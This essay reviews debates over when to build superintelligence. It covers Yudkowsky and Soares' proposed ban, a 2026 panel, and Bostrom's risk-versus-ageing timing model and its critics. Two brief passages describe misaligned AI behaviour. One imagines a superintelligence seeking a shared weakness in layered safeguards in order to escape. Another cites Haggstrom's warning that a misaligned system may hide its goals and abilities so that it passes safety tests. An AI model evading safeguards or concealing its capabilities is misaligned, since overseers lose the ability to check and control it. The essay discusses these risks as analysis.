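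The belief that history is accelerating is older than computers. In 1904 the historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" from the growth of coal extraction, and he later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 or earlier. Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, growing fast and then levelling off, but that new technologies keep replacing old ones, so overall progress stays exponential. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, thinks overall progress will level off as well. But one of Modis's own curves led him to expect internet use to settle at about 72 per cent of people, and in the United States it has reached about 92 per cent.

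Fisher and Severini identify three questions on which people have to take a position:

- whether intelligence can exist outside biology, and whether anyone could recognise it there
- how far into the future forecasters can sensibly look
- whether innovations will outpace the bottlenecks that hold progress back

They think science cannot settle any of these, but the third looks at least partly factual. They cite research which found that research productivity may be halving about every 13 years. At that rate, keeping progress steady for 39 years would take eight times as much research effort. A company whose AI could do researchers' work might supply that effort by buying hardware. Whether that would be enough depends on how much of the work AI can do and how quickly the remaining problems get harder. Good's intelligence explosion depends on the same quantities, some of which are measurable.

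Fisher and Severini are more persuasive about how confident people should be. They note that Bostrom rejected Kurzweil's and Vinge's arguments for a date and relied on surveys of experts instead. In the more recent survey, only 31 per cent of those invited replied, and about 68 per cent of respondents came from conferences that the pollsters had run. People who already took AGI seriously were probably more likely to answer, so the expert opinion in these surveys may reflect the singularitarians' own expectations.

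They also warn that belief in AGI's inevitability could help make it inevitable. A government or company that expects somebody to build AGI has a strong reason to do so first, which gives its rivals more reason to race. This applies to risk-focused founders as well as enthusiasts.

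## Whether people now alive gain from building superintelligence soon

Max More and Eliezer Yudkowsky both claim to defend people alive today. More warns that ageing will kill them all unless AI helps to stop it, and Yudkowsky warns that AI will kill them all sooner. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) calculates how much risk of dying from AI those people should accept for a chance to escape ageing, and concludes that they should often accept a great deal. Haggstrom writes that this conclusion shocked readers who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk.

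### The case for a ban

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that building superintelligence with anything like today's methods would cause human extinction. Engineers train current AI systems instead of writing them line by line, so they can't read a system's goals or set them directly. If a superintelligence had the wrong goals, nobody would be left to try again. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to ban advanced AI, the computing centres it needs and research into better algorithms. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the book's website, suggests wording for a treaty to do this, with no time limit. The drafters say that they are not policymakers and know little about international law.

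Yudkowsky and Soares hope to reach superintelligence eventually. Their *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?* calls "now or never" a false dichotomy. They think alignment, the problem of giving an AI goals that people would endorse, is solvable, but not by today's researchers. *Why would making humans smarter help?*, from If Anyone Builds It, compares these researchers to alchemists, who sincerely believed they knew how to turn lead into gold.

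Yudkowsky and Soares don't think an AI could solve the problem for us either, because an AI clever enough to do so would already be dangerous and nobody could check its answer. The second claim is too strong, since people can often check a solution they could not have found, as mathematicians do with proofs. But a plan for controlling a superintelligence would be harder to check than a proof, and testing it might be fatal.

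They would therefore shut down the AI companies first and then explore several ways forward. They think the most promising is to use biotechnology to make some researchers a step or two cleverer than Einstein. Those researchers would still need years or decades to solve alignment, so they could not do it during an AI race. *If Anyone Builds It* concedes that the plan's success is very uncertain.

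Many people would die of old age during a ban that long. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that delay would lead to more deaths only if superintelligence did not kill the same people. They think the sick have better chances without superintelligence, because doctors can keep developing gene therapies and cancer vaccines with help from AI systems that do only medical research. Technicians can also preserve the brains of people who die in the meantime, and an AI able to offer immortality could "almost surely" revive them later.

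A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *A mini-rant abut AI and longevity*, argues that researchers would probably defeat ageing much faster by working on it directly. It estimates that redirecting the hundreds of billions of dollars now spent on superintelligence each year to longevity research would increase that field's funding at least a hundredfold. But a ban on AI would not move the money to longevity research, because investors expect AI to make them rich in ways that have little to do with ageing. Even with that much money, the field could not soon hire a hundred times as many good biologists.

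Brain preservation is a better answer to More, though few people have arranged it and nobody has shown that it works. The median doctor in the 2025 survey thought a well-preserved patient had about a one-in-four chance of keeping enough information to make revival possible. For a dying person, preservation is better than hurrying to build superintelligence only if the hurried attempt has less than about a one-in-four chance of going well. Yudkowsky and Soares think its chance is far lower, but many technophiles disagree.

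### The January 2026 panel

The former Extropians More, Yudkowsky, Anders Sandberg and Natasha Vita-More debated this in an online panel on 9 January 2026. The Human+ AI Project, which appears on Vita-More's website, describes it as an unmoderated discussion that Ray Kurzweil opened. According to the announcement, *AI and Human Change*, Yudkowsky would argue for a global halt, and More would defend his "proactionary principle", which favours progress guided by informed risk-taking.

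Much of the argument was about how certain disaster is. Yudkowsky used the example of the paperclip maximiser, an imagined AI that kills people because it wants their atoms for paperclips. The Human+ AI Project objects that such metaphors rely on rigid goals, leave out the feedback and oversight that shape real systems, and "collapse possibility into inevitability". This is a fair complaint about Yudkowsky's certainty, but a disaster can be likely without being inevitable, and even a one-in-five chance that everyone dies would be a strong reason for caution.

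Other panellists favoured the "Swiss cheese" model of safety, in which several imperfect safeguards each catch some of what the others miss. Suppose each of five safeguards misses one dangerous system in five. If the misses are independent, about one dangerous system in 3,000 gets past all five, but if the safeguards share a weakness, as many as one in five might. A superintelligence trying to escape would search for such a weakness, so the model suits today's systems better than the ones Yudkowsky fears.

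Mindplex also reports that Yudkowsky would count his proposed treaty as a success if humanity survived, even if enforcing it started a conventional war. Whether he or More is right about people alive today depends partly on how likely an AI disaster must be to outweigh the chance of escaping ageing.

### Surgery or Russian roulette

Bostrom compares the AI race to risky heart surgery, whereas its critics often compare it to Russian roulette. A patient with severe heart disease may die on the operating table, but will die before long without the operation. Bostrom does not think forgoing superintelligence is safe, because about 170,000 people die every day.

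He starts with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, people alive today can expect about 40 more years on average, which is roughly the global life expectancy of 73 minus the median age. With it, he assumes that medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 per cent a year. At that rate people would live for another 1,400 years on average. If *x* is the probability that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

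(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any *x* below about 97 per cent. For example, at a risk of 90 per cent, average remaining life expectancy would be 140 years instead of 40, despite a nine in ten chance that everyone would die at once.

The highest acceptable risk depends heavily on whether AI can stop ageing or only cure diseases. If success brought 60 more years instead of 1,400, the limit would fall to 33 per cent. If those 60 years were also twice as good as life today, it would be 67 per cent. So the case for accepting enormous risks requires AI to do far more than improve present medicine.

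Bostrom leaves uploading out because rejuvenation alone is enough for his argument. Uploads with regular back-ups could live far longer than 1,400 years, so he considers that figure conservative. He also wants to avoid questions he calls "arcane", including the moral status of digital minds. Someone who thinks an upload would be only a copy can therefore still accept the calculation. Including uploads would barely change the result. If success brought a million years of life, the limit would rise from 97 to 99.996 per cent.

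### How long to wait

Nobody has to choose between launching now and never launching. If safety research reduces the danger over time, people can wait, but some of them will die in the meantime. In Bostrom's model, it is worth waiting a little longer as long as

yearly fall in catastrophe risk + death rate after success > present death rate × chance of success

The left side is the gain from waiting a year. It includes the death rate after success because a year of waiting is also a year of life, worth 1/1,400 of the prize. The right side is the loss from waiting, which is the chance of dying during the year and missing a launch that would have succeeded.

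Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 50 per cent now and shrinks by a tenth of its current level each year, while 1 person in 40 dies each year. In the first year, waiting lowers the risk by 5 percentage points and loses 2.5 per cent of the 50 per cent chance of success, or 1.25 points, so it is clearly worthwhile. By the tenth year, the risk is falling by only about 1.9 points. The extra year of life adds 0.07 points, for a total gain of about 2 points. The chance of success is by then around 81 per cent, so the loss from waiting has also risen to about 2 points.

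The exact answer comes from Bostrom's formula

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p*(*m* + *r*) / (*m* − *n*)]

where *p* is the starting risk, *m* the present death rate (1/40) and *n* the death rate after success (1/1,400). The rate at which the risk shrinks, *r*, is 0.105 if it falls by a tenth a year. The best wait is 9.4 years, and the risk at launch is then 19 per cent. Someone alive today would have a 64 per cent chance of reaching the world after a successful launch, compared with 50 per cent if the launch happened now. About a fifth of the people alive today would die waiting.

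Other assumptions about what people want change the result. If people discount future years of life at 3 per cent a year, they value a year less the longer they have to wait for it. Distant centuries then matter less, but an early death is still nearly as bad, so people should be more careful. If life after success is much better than life now, discounting has the opposite effect, because impatient people want to reach the better life sooner. The table gives the results for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

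| Assumption | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 9.4 years | 19% |
| 3% yearly discount | 11.3 years | 15% |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good | 6.7 years | 25% |
| 3% discount, later life ten times as good | 4.1 years | 32% |
| 3% discount, later life twice as good, and people dislike gambling with their lives | 8.4 years | 21% |

The last row takes into account that few people would toss a coin to either double their remaining years or die at once. Bostrom bases the strength of this reluctance on health economists' estimates of how people value extra years. Including this reluctance lengthens the wait by less than two years.

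The speed of safety research matters more. If the risk halved every year, a wait of 3.9 years would be enough. If it fell by only 1 per cent of its current level each year, waiting would achieve so little that it would be best to launch immediately, at a risk of 50 per cent. If it fell by a tenth each year, launching immediately would be best whenever the starting risk was below about 19 per cent, so a one-in-ten chance of killing everyone would not justify any delay.

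Readers on a forum where Bostrom posted the paper doubted some of his numbers. One called 1,400 years arbitrary and wrongly thought that a million would make immediate launch the best choice in nearly every case. In the worked example, that change would shorten the wait only from 9.4 years to 9.1, because when the possible gain is this large, the best timing depends on the chance of living to receive it.

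The death rate is a weaker assumption. The model gives everyone a 1-in-40 chance of dying each year, so the average person lives for 40 more years. In reality, most people die when they are old. At 170,000 deaths a day, just under 0.8 per cent of the world's population dies each year, compared with 2.5 per cent in the model. With the lower rate, the best wait in the worked example is about 20 years. The best wait for people alive now is probably a little shorter, because their death rate will rise as they age, but Bostrom's simplification makes delay look considerably more harmful than it is.

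The best date also differs from person to person. In the same example, someone who expects to live ten more years should wait less than four months and accept a 48 per cent risk, while someone who expects to live 60 more years should wait almost 13 years, until the risk has fallen to 13 per cent. Bostrom adds that poor or miserable people have less to lose and more to gain from an early launch, so he argues that governments should want superintelligence sooner if they give extra weight to the worst-off.

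Yudkowsky and Soares could use the same model to defend their ban. Suppose, for illustration, that the risk is 99 per cent today and that cleverer researchers could reduce it to 10 per cent after a 30-year ban. Even if 1 in 40 people died each year, someone alive today would have a 42 per cent chance of reaching safe superintelligence with the ban, compared with 1 per cent if it were launched now. But if today's risk were 50 per cent, the same ban would lower that person's chances from 50 per cent to 42. A person who cares only about people alive today could therefore support or oppose a long ban, depending on how large the risk is and how much researchers could reduce it.

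### Moving fast, then pausing

Safety research may progress unevenly. Until AGI exists, researchers have to study weaker systems and guess which findings will carry over. Once they have AGI, they can examine it, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help with their work. Bostrom expects very fast progress for the first weeks or months, fast progress for about another year, and then diminishing returns.

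If Bostrom is right, a late pause is more useful than an early one. Suppose the risk is 20 per cent when AGI is ready. A year's work on the finished system might halve it, and deaths during that year would offset only about 2 of the 10 percentage points gained. The same year spent earlier might reduce the risk by only 2 points. Bostrom therefore advises developers to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then being ready to pause for some months, or perhaps a few years, before using it at full scale. In one of his cases, AGI is five years away by default, but it would be best to speed up and launch after 1.3 years.

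During the pause, developers could use test results to decide when to launch. In Bostrom's model of testing, developers start by thinking the risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 per cent, an average of 50 per cent. A system fails each test with a probability equal to its risk. By Bayes' rule, one pass would lower the developers' estimate to about 20 per cent, and one failure would raise it to about 80 per cent. They would launch quickly after repeated passes and keep working after repeated failures.

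Safety testing works only if dangerous systems are more likely to fail than safe ones. In criticising Amodei, Haggstrom warns that a misaligned superintelligence may hide both its goals and its abilities, and he thinks existing models are beginning to show the situational awareness this would require. Developers learn nothing from a pass if dangerous systems pass as often as safe ones, and they could be misled if dangerous systems pass more often.

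Bostrom also worries that a badly designed pause could do harm. If it came too early, people might consider it pointless and refuse to pause again when it mattered. Developers might move to less careful countries or to secret military projects. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so AI would leap ahead when the pause ended. A temporary pause might become permanent. A forum critic replied that the worry about pausing too early might have applied in 2023 but no longer does. Amodei's reasons for calling for a slower pace later in 2026 support this reply.

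Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its lead over competitors on safety work. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any developer's current lead is only a few months, while the period of fast safety progress might last more than a year. Without a larger lead or an agreement among competitors, the developer would have to launch or fall behind before it gained most of the benefit. He thinks the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres were idle. His advice to hurry is therefore much riskier if nobody has arranged the pause beforehand.

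### The missing generations

The model counts only people alive now. Bostrom's 2003 justification for a ten-million-year delay depended on counting all possible future people. He cites that conclusion without withdrawing it. He had also accepted in 2003 that speed matters to people already alive, and *Superintelligence 27* lists the same point among the ideas in his 2014 book. So he has mainly changed which group of people he writes about.

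The 2026 method gives a very different answer when applied to future generations. If humanity could flourish for another billion years, each equally valuable, a year's delay would lose a billionth of that value. In the worked example, people should wait about 170 years, until the risk is about one in a hundred million, provided that research keeps reducing it at the same rate and nothing else destroys civilisation first. Everyone alive today would be dead by then, barring advances in medicine or successful brain preservation.

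Most people probably fall between these views. One forum critic changed the model to assume that people would give up 10 per cent of their own life expectancy for the sake of later generations. In the worked example, even this modest concern for the future lengthens the wait from 9 years to almost 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19 per cent to 6.

Bostrom told his critics that he does not consider the person-affecting view correct by itself. He thinks it may be one part of a more complicated view, and that philosophers can learn from working out each part separately. He had planned to analyse the impersonal view too, but postponed this because the paper was already long. Haggstrom calls the restriction to the person-affecting view "a kind of deniability clause". He thinks Bostrom is responsible for what he chose to publish first, since misaligned superintelligence might arrive before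 the analysis of the impersonal view.

Philosophers often work out the consequences of views they do not fully hold, as Bostrom had done for the impersonal view. But the paper's abstract presents the surgery comparison and the advice about harbours as general statements about superintelligence. Although the subtitle and abstract mention the restriction to existing people, readers who remember only the comparison and the advice will miss it.

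### Consent and what people value

Haggstrom complains that Bostrom's paper never mentions consent. A patient can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a superintelligence that might kill everyone. Haggstrom accepts that requiring everyone's consent would amount to a ban, since someone would always refuse, so he would instead require the informed consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick and dying whether they would put their families in danger for a possible cure.

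A ban on building superintelligence would also impose a choice on people who had not agreed to it. A dying person who would gladly take the gamble cannot do so alone, and neither can a cautious person avoid it alone. This weakens the objection that building it imposes a risk without consent, but doesn't remove it, because most people think it is worse to expose someone to a new danger without asking than to fail to rescue them. Voters could use Bostrom's calculation to understand what is at stake, but it cannot replace their decision.

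Many people also want more from the future than a long life for themselves. Forum critics mentioned happy children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Haggstrom thinks that an average person, asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept in exchange for living to 1,000, would be astonished by the question rather than answer 95 per cent or 1 per cent. He considers it paternalistic to gamble with people's lives on the theory that they are confused about what they want.

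Bostrom thinks concern for other people roughly cancels out, because grandparents may prefer to wait for the sake of their grandchildren, while young people may want to hurry for the sake of their grandparents. That may be right for wishes about particular relatives, but it doesn't work for the wish that humanity should continue, because few people have the opposite wish. Bostrom answered that this wish belongs in the impersonal analysis. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on future generations. A critic replied that caring less about future people is very different from not minding extinction as long as everyone alive dies happy.

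Bostrom also considers the view that a life is full after about 70 years, which would justify a much longer wait. He rejects it because people probably associate extra years with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. There is good evidence that old people want to live even now. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year to spend the rest of it in excellent health. But the study doesn't show whether they would risk everyone else's life to live longer.

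The simplest version of the model also treats the certain death of a share of humanity as equivalent to an equal chance that everyone dies. In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of doom can also mean the expected share of humanity that dies at launch. One forum reader imagined killing 97 per cent of people so that the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. The average would then be 42 years per person, slightly more than the 40 they would otherwise have had. Almost nobody would accept this, which suggests that average life expectancy leaves out something important about how a society should treat its members. Other readers objected that the model treats death as the worst outcome. If AI let a few powerful people enslave everyone else, many people might live for centuries in conditions worse than death.

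### Ways to make waiting cheaper

Several forum readers asked why the paper does not mention brain preservation, which would let some people wait out the delay. Bostrom replied that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would make it reasonable to wait longer. He thinks there is a decent chance that existing methods preserve people successfully. But he noted that hardly anyone has signed up for preservation in decades, and he expects new treatments for ageing to spread more easily.

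If technicians preserved everyone who died during the delay and a successful superintelligence could revive 40 per cent of them, the best delay in the worked example would be about 15 years instead of 9. If medicine instead cut the death rate to a tenth of the model's figure, the best delay would be about 32 years. Bostrom treats falling death rates as a variation on his main results. A forum critic wanted him to estimate how likely they are over the next few decades, which is a reasonable request because his case for urgency depends on how many people die during the delay.

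### Misuse of the 97 per cent figure

Haggstrom says the thought of policymakers getting hold of the paper gives him nightmares. He worries particularly that it might encourage Amodei, who he thinks already has strong motives to race ahead. A forum critic predicted that people would quote the paper loosely, as if a technically correct life-expectancy calculation showed that AI companies should go faster.

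Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, because nobody controls when superintelligence arrives and attempts to change the date have other effects. When a critic said he should have stated his main assumptions more prominently, he answered that they were in the title. But his practical advice is clear enough for a company to use in its own defence, and few people who repeat it will include his warnings.

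Even on Bostrom's assumptions, a 97 per cent risk would rarely justify launching now. The figure comes from comparing an immediate launch with never launching. If the risk started at 97 per cent and fell each year by a tenth of its remaining value, the best wait under the formula would be more than 15 years. An immediate launch would be best only if waiting did almost nothing to reduce the risk. A company that cited the figure as a reason to hurry would therefore also have to argue that its own safety research would barely reduce the risk.
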